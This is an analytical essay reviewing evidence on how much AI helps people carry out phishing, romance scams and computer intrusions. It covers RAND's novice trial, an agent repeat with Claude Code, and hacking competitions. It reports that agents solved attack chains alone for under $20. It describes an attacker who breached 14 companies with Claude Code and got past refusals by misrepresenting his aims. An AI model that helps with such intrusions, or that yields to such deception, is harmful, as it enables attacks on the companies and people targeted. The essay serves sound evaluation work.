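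The AI's lead in the policy conversations seems to come from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with debaters who had practised against it (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). This advantage may matter less for a single phishing email, since the target never sees how long it took to write, but it could matter more for fraud that involves long conversations. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2025 study of romance scams, participants chatted for a week with an AI agent and with human operators without knowing that one was an AI. They complied with 46 per cent of the AI's requests and 18 per cent of the humans'.

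When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less to a phisher than to a political campaign, because the target of a phishing email only has to trust it for a moment.

None of the four experiments included people who could use AI while they wrote. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. Debaters who had trained with the AI argued without it, so their result counts as human-only. The experiments are strong evidence that an AI can beat skilled people at this task, but they don't show whether a skilled person directing the AI would do better than the AI alone.

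## RAND's trial with 157 people and its repeat with an AI agent

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people with limited skill attack computers. RAND ran a randomised trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026 and published the results in May 2026. Almost everyone failed the harder challenges, with or without AI. Four weeks later, Sperisen and colleagues, who had all worked on the trial, reported that an AI agent given the same challenges had solved each one in under an hour.

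Together, the two reports give results on the same tasks for people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone, which Meta's tests of Llama 3 did not. They still don't give a usable figure for the operator contribution, because the agent ran on newer models than the ones people used in the trial.

### Design of the trial

The trial focused on attackers less skilled than expert hackers. RAND sorted participants into skill tiers and compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. About half of the 157 participants had access to AI, and the rest did not.

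The tasks were three attack chains, each a sequence of dependent steps that make up a complete attack. They covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Each chain was a series of questions, so the researchers could see how far people got. Participants had eight hours.

The people with AI used chatbots, which they could ask for advice or code, but they had to carry out the attack themselves. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The headline results average across these models, so the effect would look small if one model helped a lot and the others hardly at all. If people were split evenly, only about 16 would have used each model, too few to compare the models reliably.

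Unlike Meta's employee study, the trial had separate people work with and without AI, so practice can't explain a difference between the groups.

### What the trial found

| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in completing the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost none, with or without AI | Almost none, with or without AI |
| Speed with AI, among people who finished a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

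RAND describes its estimates of uplift in completing the chains, and of the difference in speed, as generally statistically insignificant. It also found that novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, and that half of the people with AI had a chatbot refuse to answer at least once.

An uplift of 18 percentage points would matter if it were the true figure. Whether it is statistically significant depends on how many novices there were and how many of them finished without AI. With 157 participants, each group had about 78 people. The table below gives approximate 95 per cent intervals for an 18-point uplift under different assumed shares of novices and completion rates.

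| Novices in each group | Completion rises from 10% to 28% | Completion rises from 40% to 58% |
|---|---|---|
| 78 (all participants) | 6 to 30 points | 3 to 33 points |
| 39 (half of participants) | 1 to 35 points | −4 to 40 points |
| 26 (a third of participants) | −3 to 39 points | −9 to 45 points |

If everyone in the trial had been a novice, an 18-point uplift would have been significant at either completion rate. If only half or a third of the sample were novices, the confidence interval can easily include zero. With 39 novices in each group, a rise from 40 to 58 per cent means about 16 people finished without AI and 23 with it, a difference of seven people. If three of those seven had failed to finish, the measured uplift would have been about 10 points.

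A trial of that size would also probably miss a true uplift of 18 percentage points, from 40 to 58 per cent. With 39 novices in each group, researchers would get a significant result only a little over a third of the time. They would need about 117 in each group to get one 80 per cent of the time.

The result for novices on the easiest chain is therefore compatible with the chatbots giving no help or a great deal of help. RAND's heading for this finding, "limited evidence of uplift", is a fair description and more careful than Meta's "insignificant uplift".

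The comparison between novices and technical participants is weaker still, because it combines the uncertainty of two uplift estimates. If each of the four groups had 39 people, and AI raised the novices' success rate from 40 to 58 per cent and the technical participants' from 60 to 65, the novices' uplift would be 13 points larger, but the interval for that difference would run from about −18 to 44 points. RAND says the pattern may reflect the "skill-levelling" found in other studies, where AI helps the weakest performers most and narrows the gap. That may be right, but the technical participants could also have had less room to improve. If 80 per cent of them could finish the easiest chain without AI, their uplift couldn't exceed 20 points however good the chatbot was.

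A single significant result in a set like this would also be weak evidence that AI had an effect. Three chains and two tiers make six estimates. If AI had no effect and the estimates were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one looked significant.

### When almost nobody finishes

The trial had a floor effect on the harder chains, meaning they were so difficult that nearly everyone got the lowest possible score. The difference between the groups is then close to zero, regardless of how much the AI helped people make partial progress.

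In a hypothetical six-step chain, people without AI complete one step on average and people with AI complete four. If nobody in either group finishes the chain, the measured uplift in completions is zero, just as it would be if the AI were useless. Counting completed steps would show the difference, which might matter a good deal for a forecast because people who are two steps short need much less help from the next model than people who are five steps short.

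The near-zero result is firmer than the 18-point result, though only on whether people can finish an attack. If none of 78 people with AI complete a chain, the true success rate for similar people is probably no higher than about 4 per cent. That rules out the chatbots of 2025 having let large numbers of such people carry out the harder attacks within eight hours.

A trial of this size can't reliably distinguish a 2 per cent success rate from zero. If the true rate were 2 per cent, there would be about a one in five chance that nobody in a group of 78 succeeded. The difference would matter across a large population, because if 10,000 people made the attempt, a 2 per cent rate would mean 200 successful attacks.

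A trial's ability to detect uplift thus depends on how difficult its tasks are. It can show little uplift among technical participants if most of them can finish a chain unaided, and it has no completions to compare if nobody can finish. Researchers can guard against both problems by using tasks that range from easy to hard and by scoring partial progress. RAND could score partial progress because it divided its chains into questions.

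### Help with getting started

Novices' largest gains came on the first questions. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and contrasts it with "execution" uplift, which improves performance on every task in the chain. RAND suggests that AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue.

The distinction matters because the steps of a chain depend on one another. A person's chance of completing the chain is the chance of passing the first step, times the chance of passing the second after reaching it, and so on. Suppose that without AI, 50 per cent of novices pass the first step and 60 per cent of those who reach any later step pass it. AI could raise only the first step's pass rate, to 80 per cent, or only the pass rate at each later step, to 75 per cent.

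| Invented chain | Completion without AI | AI helps with the first step only | AI helps with the later steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 11% | 17% | 21% |
| 10 steps | 0.5% | 0.8% | 3.8% |

Help with the first step multiplies the completion rate by 1.6 (80 ÷ 50), however long the chain is. This adds 6 percentage points on the short chain and almost nothing on the long one. Help with the later steps compounds because a person benefits from it at every step. So if AI mainly gets novices started, it should give some uplift on short, easy chains and hardly any on long, hard ones. RAND's results follow that pattern, though other explanations would also fit them.

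Uplift at the later steps is hard to measure because AI changes who reaches them. Simply comparing pass rates with and without AI among the people who reached a step can therefore mislead. Take a hypothetical trial with 100 novices in each group. Without AI, the 40 ablest reach the fourth step and 30 of them pass, a rate of 75 per cent. With AI, 40 similarly able people reach it and 32 pass, but 30 weaker people also reach it and only 12 of them pass. The overall rate is then 44 out of 70, or 63 per cent. The comparison makes AI look harmful at this step, even though it helped the able novices and got some of the others further than they would have gone alone.

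Counting everybody assigned to each group avoids this error. In the example, 44 out of 100 people with AI get past the fourth step, compared with 30 out of 100 without it. This comparison correctly measures the total effect up to that point, but it combines help with the fourth step and help with the first three. To isolate execution uplift, researchers could start some participants partway through the chain, with the earlier steps already done.

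The part of the uplift that comes from motivation may not carry over to real attacks. A volunteer who is stuck after an hour has little reason to continue, and a chatbot that always has another suggestion may keep them trying. A criminal who expects to make money already has a reason to continue. But encouragement could keep a curious amateur from giving up. Because of this effect, RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist for longer.

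### Speed among the people who finished

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Both comparisons leave out everyone who failed. Because AI can affect who finishes, the finishers with AI may differ from those without it, even though random assignment made the groups with and without AI alike at the start.

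Suppose four of 20 novices finish without AI, in three hours each. With AI, four similar people finish in two hours each, and another four, who would have failed without it, finish in seven hours each. AI has helped all eight, but the average time among finishers rises from 3 hours to 4.5.

A hacking competition on the Hack The Box platform showed this kind of pattern. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of the teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 per cent of the human-only teams. Among teams that solved challenges, those using AI were marginally slower on average, but among the best teams, those using AI were several times faster. The competition did not assign AI to teams at random, so the AI teams may have differed in other ways. Even so, the figures show that an average across all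 the teams that solved challenges can hide a large speed advantage.

If AI helped slower novices finish RAND's trial when they otherwise wouldn't have, the true speed-up would be greater than 2.2. The estimate could also be too high. A chatbot might send a slow but steady participant down a wrong path, so that someone who would have finished in seven hours runs out of time. The finishers with AI would then be mostly people it helped right away. The size and direction of the bias therefore depend on participants who have no recorded finishing time because they didn't finish.

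A fairer comparison would include everyone, even those who didn't finish, as the log-rank test in Meta's study did. Researchers could compare the share of each group that had finished after each hour, up to eight. Any estimate of speed will still be rough, because few people completed even the easiest chain.

### Refusals as part of the effect

Half of the participants with AI (roughly 39 of about 78) had a chatbot refuse at least one of their requests. Of those, 40 per cent (roughly 16 people) needed three or more follow-up messages. RAND found that the refusals made participants less efficient.

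The measured uplift is therefore the effect of the chatbots with their safeguards on. Meta's study measured uplift without safeguards, because it gave volunteers a version of Llama 3 that had no safety restrictions. RAND's estimate is appropriate for judging what an ordinary user could do with a commercial chatbot in late 2025. It is too low for attackers who can get past the safeguards, or who can download a comparable model and remove them.

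RAND's figures don't show how much refusals lowered the measured effect of AI access. Comparing the AI users who met refusals with those who didn't wouldn't show this either, because participants weren't randomly assigned to be refused. A person who gets further into an attack asks more explicit questions and probably meets more refusals, so the people a chatbot refused could even have done better than the rest. A third group using the same models with safeguards switched off would answer the question. The difference between the two AI groups would measure how much protection the safeguards gave, which developers and governments also want to know.

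Refusals don't always have this much effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology tasks that bear on biological weapons. Scale AI, the data company that ran the study with academic and biosecurity partners, reports that refusals did not appear to meaningfully limit access to most of the relevant information. The two trials used different models, tasks and participants, so the contrast doesn't show that safeguards against hacking are better than those for biology. It does mean that researchers can't use the same allowance for refusals in every trial.

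### The repeat with Claude Code

The newest models in the trial were about nine months old when it was published. Sperisen and colleagues repeated the challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code runs commands itself, so no one has to copy text between a chat window and the target.

The agent solved each challenge in under an hour with little guidance. Model usage fees totaled less than $20 for all the challenges. The researchers gave the agent straightforward instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. They occasionally stepped in when a program stopped responding and left the agent waiting.

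Of the three conditions, this result belongs under AI alone, with a small amount of general human input. Someone who has never studied security may still recognise a frozen program and restart it, or tell the agent to work around it.

The agent solved every challenge at least once, but this does not establish how often it would succeed. One success in a single attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 5 per cent, and three successes in three attempts with a rate as low as about 37 per cent. This uncertainty matters less to an attacker than it would with a more expensive method, because each attempt costs only a few dollars and an attacker whose first run fails can start another, at least if nobody is watching the target.

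### What changed between the two reports

On the harder chains, people with AI almost never finished, while the AI alone always finished eventually. Subtracting one result from the other would give an operator contribution close to −100 points, but that doesn't establish that people were holding the AI back, because three things changed at once between the two tests.

The models were newer. The trial used models from August 2025 or earlier, and the agent used models available in April 2026.

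The repeat replaced the chatbot with an AI agent. A person working with a chatbot has to describe the situation, read the answer, try it out and report back. If each exchange takes three minutes, that allows 160 exchanges in eight hours. An agent that needs ten seconds per command can run 360 in one hour. It also receives every error message in full, while a novice may not know which part of a message matters, or may leave that part out when reporting to the chatbot.

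The operators also changed, from recruited novices and technical participants in the trial to the researchers themselves in the repeat. The researchers knew that each challenge had a solution and probably knew what it was. Even if they gave the agent no hints, that knowledge could have affected when they intervened.

| | Participants with a chatbot | Participants with an agent | Researchers with an agent |
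|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | The trial | Missing | Missing |
| 2026 models | Missing | Missing | The repeat |

RAND has results for two of the six combinations, at opposite corners of the table. It has none for the combinations between them, so the data can't show how much of the improvement came from each change. The effect of one change may also depend on the other. For example, agent software might help a strong model a great deal but do little for a weak one, which would make mistakes faster with it.

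Running the 2025 models as agents would separate the effect of newer models from the effect of agent software. This test would need access to the old models and the challenges, but no participants. A 2025 model might have managed RAND's easiest chain as an agent, since an earlier version of Claude solved nearly half the challenges of a multi-day Airbnb hacking competition in under an hour. Anthropic, which entered Claude in the competition, took this as a sign that Claude could do simpler tasks quickly.

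It is more doubtful that an agent built on a 2025 model could have completed the harder chains. UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a slightly later model than those in the trial, could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The institute limited computing in this test, which it says makes models look weaker than they are. An attacker may also be satisfied with much less than 80 per cent reliability. Still, the estimate suggests that such an agent would have struggled to finish long chains dependably, and that newer models account for a good part of the improvement.

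There is also evidence that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by hacking ability. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13. When Booz Allen connected it to a scaffold with hacking tools, it rivalled the top model, Anthropic's Mythos, which had scored about 67 points more. Booz Allen ran and scored the test itself, but the result makes it hard to dismiss the switch from chatbot to agent as a minor detail in RAND's comparison.

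The other important missing test is of novices using the agent. It would show whether people without security knowledge can get the researchers' result. A first test could be small because the predicted effect is so large. If nine in ten novices could solve a challenge with Claude Code, the chance that five or fewer of ten participants would succeed is under 0.2 per cent.

One of the three quantities, the AI-alone result minus the human-only result, can still be estimated despite the change of models. People without AI probably did not become much better at hacking between 2025 and 2026, so the trial's control group remains a reasonable baseline for the newer agent. Hardly anyone in that group finished the harder chains, so the difference on those chains is about as large as the agent's success rate, and could be close to 100 percentage points if the agent is reliable. The uplift RAND measured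 with chatbots on the same chains was close to zero.

### One agent using what another had left behind

In at least one run, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had made earlier. Sperisen and colleagues describe this as a possible "piggy-back" attack. If a company only partly repairs a system after a break-in, a later agent may find and use what the first attacker left. The second break-in would then be cheaper than tests on clean systems predict, and investigators would have more trouble working out who did what.

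This is a useful security observation, but it contaminates the test because the later model had an easier task than the earlier one. The later model's time and cost therefore don't measure how well it would have done from the start. If researchers always ran one model first, the other would look faster and cheaper even if the two were equally capable. The practice effect in Meta's employee study was a similar problem.

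The contamination doesn't undermine the main finding in the same way. A model that made progress on an untouched system did so without help from traces, and the next model still had to recognise the traces it found. The contamination does make it less certain whether each model could have solved each challenge independently, and how much that would have cost. The total of under $20 may also be somewhat low, though almost any attacker could afford several times that amount.

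Testers can prevent the problem by restoring the target from a clean copy before every run. They also need to check the attacking machine, because notes, downloaded files and command histories can reveal as much as changes to the target. They can then read the agent's record of its actions to see whether it found a route itself or came across one left from an earlier run. The same precautions apply to trials in which people take turns on the same machines.

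### Whether novices could now do this

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no hacking expertise can now solve all the challenges in less than an hour, provided that they can install Claude Code. They also consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. (An unpatched system is one whose owner hasn't installed the fix for a known flaw.)

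On the challenges themselves, a novice using the agent would probably get much the same result as the researchers, because the instructions contained no expert knowledge, the agent did the technical work, and the researchers only had to deal with stalled programs.

Participants in the trial had chatbots that could explain and write code, but most still couldn't turn that help into a finished attack. An agent removes many of the points at which a novice could go wrong, but not all. A novice might interrupt a run that is going well, accept the agent's claim to have finished when it hasn't, or give up after one refusal. Only a test with novices can show how common those mistakes are.

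Reports of real attacks suggest that low-skilled people can accomplish a lot with an agent. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) covers an investigation by the security researchers OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server an attacker had taken over. The attacker mostly gave Claude Code brief, vague requests, and the agent worked out the technical details. It refused some requests, mainly when he asked how to make money from stolen data, but he got past most refusals by misrepresenting what he was doing. The logs document break-ins at 14 or more companies.

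His case also bears on RAND's proviso about installation. He had copied Claude Code from a software developer's machine instead of installing it, and had also stored other people's copies. Being unable to install the software is a weak barrier for an attacker who can steal a working copy. But someone who routinely steals software installations probably already knows more about breaking into computers than RAND's novices did.

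GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists a comparable case from February 2026. A low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign and broke into devices that had weak passwords and lacked basic protection. Because these devices were easy targets, the case supports RAND's expectation about neglected systems more than it supports any claim about well-defended ones.

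The two cases show that a low-skilled person with AI can break into real companies, but not that a typical novice would. Neither case gives a success rate, because nobody knows how many people tried the same thing and failed. People who fail rarely leave 1,000 recorded sessions for researchers to study.

RAND's challenges also had no one defending the system. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and that testing offence alone misses what AI does for defenders. Active defenders could also make the human operator matter again, because somebody has to judge when to stop, what to hide and whether an alarm has gone off. The attacker in the OALABS case was poor at this. He left his complete session logs on someone else's server, and he had asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it.

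## Hacking competitions in which people and AI agents faced the same challenges

RAND's participants used 2025 chatbots and its agent ran on 2026 models, so it is unclear how much of the gap between them was due to the people. In a study of a student hacking competition, published in February 2026, researchers at William & Mary and IBM removed that difference. They gave competitors a chat assistant built on three Claude models and ran AI agents on the same models and challenges. The best agent scored higher than all but one of the human teams. The researchers concluded that the people often limited the assisted teams more than the models did.

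Competitions are a convenient place to compare people with AI agents. Organisers write new challenges, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, and the hidden flags make scoring automatic. Anthropic uses competitions as one way to evaluate its models' hacking ability. The drawback is that people choose whether to enter and often whether to use AI, which matters most in the larger events.

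### A competition with the models held constant

The student competition lasted 24 hours and had 17 challenges worth 7,700 points in total. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, 17 had never entered a hacking competition before, and only three rated themselves highly enough for the researchers to class them as experts.

The assistant was a web page where participants could chat with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the three. The assistant could search a library of security documents, but participants had to run commands on their own computers and paste the results back, much as Meta's employees did with Llama 3. The researchers collected 2,299 messages from 38 people.

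The researchers gave the agents a file with the information that competitors had received about each challenge. They used four scaffolds: Claude Code, two research scaffolds designed for capture-the-flag challenges (the NYU agent and the Cybench agent), and a proprietary agent that its developers ran for the study. Each scaffold ran with each of the three models, making 12 combinations. An agent had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a larger budget each time ($3, $5 and $10 for Sonnet 4.5).

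### How competitors used the assistant

Before the competition, about 60 per cent of participants expected to refine solutions with the AI, a similar share expected to ask it to check their ideas, and 41 per cent expected to reject some of its suggestions. In the logs, these three habits had an average prevalence of 16 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for delegation. Participants most commonly pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this".

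Most participants had also said they preferred to understand code before running it, but they typically ran a suggested command and pasted back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the commands. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six of the logs and thought participants were often just carrying messages between the AI and the computer. On harder challenges, people with little security knowledge followed the AI when its approach was wrong. Some kept submitting the same challenge, hoping for a better answer.

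Higher-scoring teams gave the AI whole challenges early on, which earned them the easy points, and later split the harder challenges into smaller tasks. Lower-scoring teams gave the AI larger tasks as the competition went on.

Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62 per cent of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27 per cent for those with less experience. The more experienced group also used recognised prompting techniques much more often. The researchers take this as evidence that skill with AI matters. They are probably right, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

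A "task" in these figures is whatever the participant asked for, from a single command to a complete challenge. Someone who splits a challenge into four requests and gets good answers to three has a success rate of 75 per cent without capturing a flag, while someone who delegates the whole challenge and makes the same progress has a success rate of zero. The figures exclude tasks whose outcome the researchers couldn't determine, which were a third of all those that ended (221 of 663).

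AI experience is also hard to separate from security experience, because the researchers measured it by asking how many security challenges a person had solved with AI. Of the 19 participants with high security knowledge, only three had little AI experience, so the other 16 must have been among the 19 with high AI experience. The difference between 62 and 27 per cent is therefore largely a difference between people who had both and people who had neither.

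The researchers report that AI experience could make up for missing security knowledge. They say that 64 per cent of participants with high AI experience and low security knowledge reached intermediate or high scores. But the published counts leave only three people in that group, and 64 per cent of three is not a whole number of people. Unless the researchers grouped people differently for this result, it contains a mistake.

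One participant with no security background mostly asked the assistant questions and used the answers to set it new tasks. This person completed several challenges and finished second among the complete beginners. The participant believed that some of those challenges would have been impossible without the AI, which is plausible, but the study had no beginners working without AI for comparison.

### The same model with different software

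The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each agent solved.

| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second in the competition, and its model fees cost about $95. The same agent scored 1,100 with Haiku 3.5. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600 and would have come third.

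For the scaffolds tested, the choice of scaffold mattered as much as the model, which the researchers call the dominant bottleneck. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Haiku 3.5 in the best scaffold reduced the number of challenges solved by nine, and so did replacing the best scaffold with the worst while keeping Sonnet 4.5. With Haiku 3.5, the choice of scaffold made a difference of only two challenges. An interaction of this kind is one reason RAND's two results are so hard to compare.

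The two scaffolds designed for hacking challenges did worse than the more general ones. The researchers think this is because Claude Code and the proprietary agent let the model type commands directly and install whatever tools it needed, while the specialised scaffolds gave it a fixed set of custom tools, some of which didn't suit the task. The NYU agent failed both web challenges largely because its network tool couldn't hold an interactive session.

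Some of the difference may have other causes. The proprietary agent ran on a server with 64 processor cores, while the others ran on much smaller machines, and some agents lacked the administrator rights they needed to use certain tools. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote six versions of the instructions, partly in response to common failures, and reported the best result. Meta had also picked the best of three prompts in its autonomous test. Picking the best prompt after testing overstates the agent's capability if an attacker wouldn't know in advance which prompt to use.

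With so few challenges, small differences between agents are weak evidence that one is better than another. The best agent solved 12 of the 17 challenges (71 per cent), and the approximate 95 per cent interval for its success rate on challenges of the same kind is 47 to 87 per cent.

The study's published figures on where people and agents were strongest are misleading. Agents beat human teams by an average of 11 percentage points on five challenges in a mixed category that included programming and hardware. The study reports a lead of about 56 points, which is the sum of the differences on the five challenges. It also reports that human teams had the advantage in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Their lead averaged less than 4 points over three challenges, and the comparison included all 12 agents, even the weak ones. The best agent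 solved two of the three challenges, while the average human team solved about a fifth of them.

### Whether people were the bottleneck

The results suggest that people were the bottleneck. Participants and agents had the same models and challenges, but the best agents beat nearly every team, and the logs show that participants prompted the models badly. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in biology, where novices using AI did worse than the models did alone.

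The published solve rates allow a rough estimate of the operator contribution. The 43 human teams solved an average of 4.3 of the 17 challenges, or 25 per cent. The proprietary agent on Sonnet 4.5 solved 71 per cent, which puts the contribution at about −45 percentage points. The Cybench agent on the same model solved 18 per cent, which puts it at about +8. Whether people made the AI more or less effective therefore depends on which agent is used to represent "AI alone".

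These figures aren't a clean comparison of people with AI and AI alone, because 43 teams can't consist only of the 41 people in the study. The study also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't measure uplift. The students fell far short of the best agent, but the assistant may still have doubled what they could do, or it may have made no difference.

The agents also had the same speed advantage as the agent in RAND's repeat, because participants had to copy commands and output by hand. At 23 seconds each, 300 commands would take almost two hours. The median chat was nine messages long, whereas an agent kept going until it succeeded or used up its budget. Participants kept their chats short partly out of impatience and partly as a sensible response to a slow way of working.

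The three attempts also helped the agents. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a success rate of 71 per cent after three attempts could correspond to a rate as low as 34 per cent after one. This advantage was partly offset because the human teams could also try a challenge as often as they liked for 24 hours.

The study reports that the best agent reached its score in about four hours of running time, about a fifth of the time the human teams needed. The agent's average times for all 17 challenges add up to nearly 15 hours, so the four hours presumably exclude much of the time it spent on challenges it never solved. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which targets the agent will fail to breach would have to spend those hours too.

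The challenge author's reading of the logs is the best evidence about the operators because it compares people and agents on the same challenge. When a team pasted in only the challenge text, the assistant did no better than the agents. The hardest challenge involved software from unfamiliar hardware. One team added its own observations and pointed questions, and solved the whole first part. None of the three agents whose logs the author examined solved all of it. A second team added little of its own and made no progress.

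This suggests that knowledgeable operators improved on the AI and others only relayed its output. If so, the average operator contribution would describe neither group well. But the evidence is a handful of logs, and the author knew which ones came from high-scoring teams.

A better test of the bottleneck would connect the chat assistant to a simple program that runs every command it suggests and pastes back the output. Any gap between this setup and the best agent would then be due to the software, and any gap between the setup and the participants would be due to the people, including the time they needed for copying and pasting.

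### Human help for runs that had failed

The proprietary agent also has a mode in which a person can watch it work and step in. The researchers asked its developers to use this mode on the five challenges the agent had failed to solve alone. The developers solved two, raising the score from 4,900 to 5,700, a score that would have won the competition.

One of the two was a reverse-engineering challenge with a graphical program. The agent's environment had no display, so the program wouldn't start, and the agent used its whole budget trying to fix that. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to study the program's code without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it look at more of the code, but the agent did the rest of the work.

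The researchers call this way of working "pair hacking" and describe it as a natural winner. It would appeal to an attacker, who could leave most of the work to an agent and use a scarce expert only where the agent gets stuck. In this case, the expert would have had to look at five challenges instead of 17.

However, the 800 extra points don't measure the expert's value. The agent kept its points for the 12 challenges it had already solved, so the developers' involvement could only raise the score. People working with the agent from the start might have spoiled some of those 12 runs.

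The agent might also have solved some of the five on another attempt without help. If it had a one in five chance on each, it would solve at least two about a quarter of the time. Running the same five again without human input would have shown how much of the gain came from trying once more.

The helpers had built the agent and knew which challenges it had failed, and at least one of them was an experienced reverse engineer, so their success doesn't show that a novice could rescue a failed run. The missing display and the blocked file were faults in the environment that better preparation could have fixed without an expert watching. Whether fixing them counts as part of the operator's contribution depends on who would have to do it in a real attack.

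*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes another competition, a contest for AI-assisted hacking run as part of New York University's Cyber Security Awareness Week (CSAW). Its rules let people prepare an autonomous agent and monitor it, but not give it hints once it had started. The organisers rejected a run in which a person had told the agent what kinds of weakness to look for, even though it found the right answer. The interventions that took the proprietary agent to 5,700 points would have disqualified it as an autonomous entry, but CSAW's separate "hybrid" category would have allowed them if the team documented who did what.

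### NeuroGrid and the shrinking advantage

The proprietary agent had previously done well in NeuroGrid, a much larger competition that Hack The Box ran over 72 hours in November 2025. NeuroGrid had one contest for teams using AI agents and another for teams without AI, both with the same 36 challenges. 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge.

The headline claim of Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, is that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams. It reports that this advantage fell to 2.84 times among the top quarter of teams, 2.3 among the top tenth and 1.69 among the top 5 per cent. This is the competition mentioned earlier alongside RAND's speed results, in which 73 per cent of AI teams and 46 per cent of human-only teams solved at least one challenge. With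 this many teams, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The 3.2 is an average of per-challenge ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. For example, if AI teams solve one challenge 50 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent, while human teams solve them 40 and 1 per cent of the time, the ratios are 1.25 and 5. Their average is 3.1, although AI teams have only 1.3 times as many solves overall.

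NeuroGrid's actual figures give a somewhat smaller advantage when combined in the ordinary way. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved an average of 27 per cent of the challenges and human-only teams 16 per cent. Including the active teams that solved nothing lowers the averages to roughly 20 and 7 per cent, a ratio of about 2.7 and a difference of about 12 percentage points.

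The ratio can also fall while the advantage in percentage points grows. If the top human teams solved 50 per cent of the challenges and the top AI teams 85 per cent, for example, the ratio would be 1.7, but the difference would be 35 points, compared with 12 points among all teams. The published ratios therefore aren't enough to determine whether AI helped the best teams less.

The results also provide little evidence about whether AI helped beginners most. Hack The Box treats the figure for all teams as the effect on "early career" staff, and the figure for the top 5 per cent as the effect on an elite. But those groups reflect how teams finished, not their skill beforehand. The lowest-ranked AI teams may have included experienced hackers whose software didn't work, as well as novices. RAND's skill tiers don't have this problem. The top 5 per cent also included only about six AI teams, compared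 with 48 on the human side.

The advantage was 2.4 times on the easiest challenges, peaked at 3.89 times on those of medium difficulty and fell to 2.97 times on the hardest. The peak may be partly because few human-only teams solved the medium challenges. On the easiest challenges, the rates were 43 and 19 per cent, already a gap of 24 percentage points.

Hack The Box, the organiser, reports that AI teams were 1.4 times faster than human teams overall and about four times faster among the top 5 per cent, based on the median time of the teams that solved each challenge. Help Net Security's press summary, however, described AI teams as marginally slower on average. The two accounts may use different averages, and both leave out the teams that failed, as RAND's speed figures do.

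The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box presents this as evidence that people still have the edge on the hardest problems, but there were eight times as many human-only teams. If the two groups had been equally good, the best of all 1,078 teams would still have come from the human-only group 89 per cent of the time. No AI team solved three of the challenges, which is better evidence of a limit, though only as of late 2025. One AI entrant, 0ca (2025), noted in *Neurogrid CTF* that the best Claude model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had risen from 20 to 86 per cent in ten months.

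### What counted as an AI team

Hack The Box says the AI teams had human oversight, but the amount of human work could vary widely. 0ca, who came fifth with 38 of 45 flags, says he solved nothing by hand and only started agents, watched them and prompted them to try something new when they gave up.

His account shows how much that role involved. He began with a free model spread over six machines, which solved eight challenges, and moved on to stronger models for the rest. He solved five more by working interactively with Claude in a code editor, then switched to other agent software because this was becoming expensive. On the last day he tried an agent from OpenAI, which solved four challenges that the others hadn't, including two rated hard. Afterwards he thought he should have used the strongest models on every challenge from the start. His choices of model, software and budget clearly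 affected his score, though none of them required him to know how to solve a challenge.

NeuroGrid's AI teams therefore belong somewhere between the AI-assisted and AI-alone conditions, probably at different points for different teams. Hack The Box concludes that the data support people and AI working together "at every tier". But the competition had no separate group of fully autonomous agents, so Hack The Box could not have found that people made the results worse.

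The human-only results are uncertain too. A "team" could be one person. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve reports entering alone and finishing in the top four. Some teams may also have used AI against the rules. Organisers can switch off the official connection between AI models and the competition platform, but players can still open a chatbot in another window. Hack The Box's *MCP Server options for admins* acknowledges that some players already use AI. Any such use by human-only teams would have made the measured advantage of AI too small.

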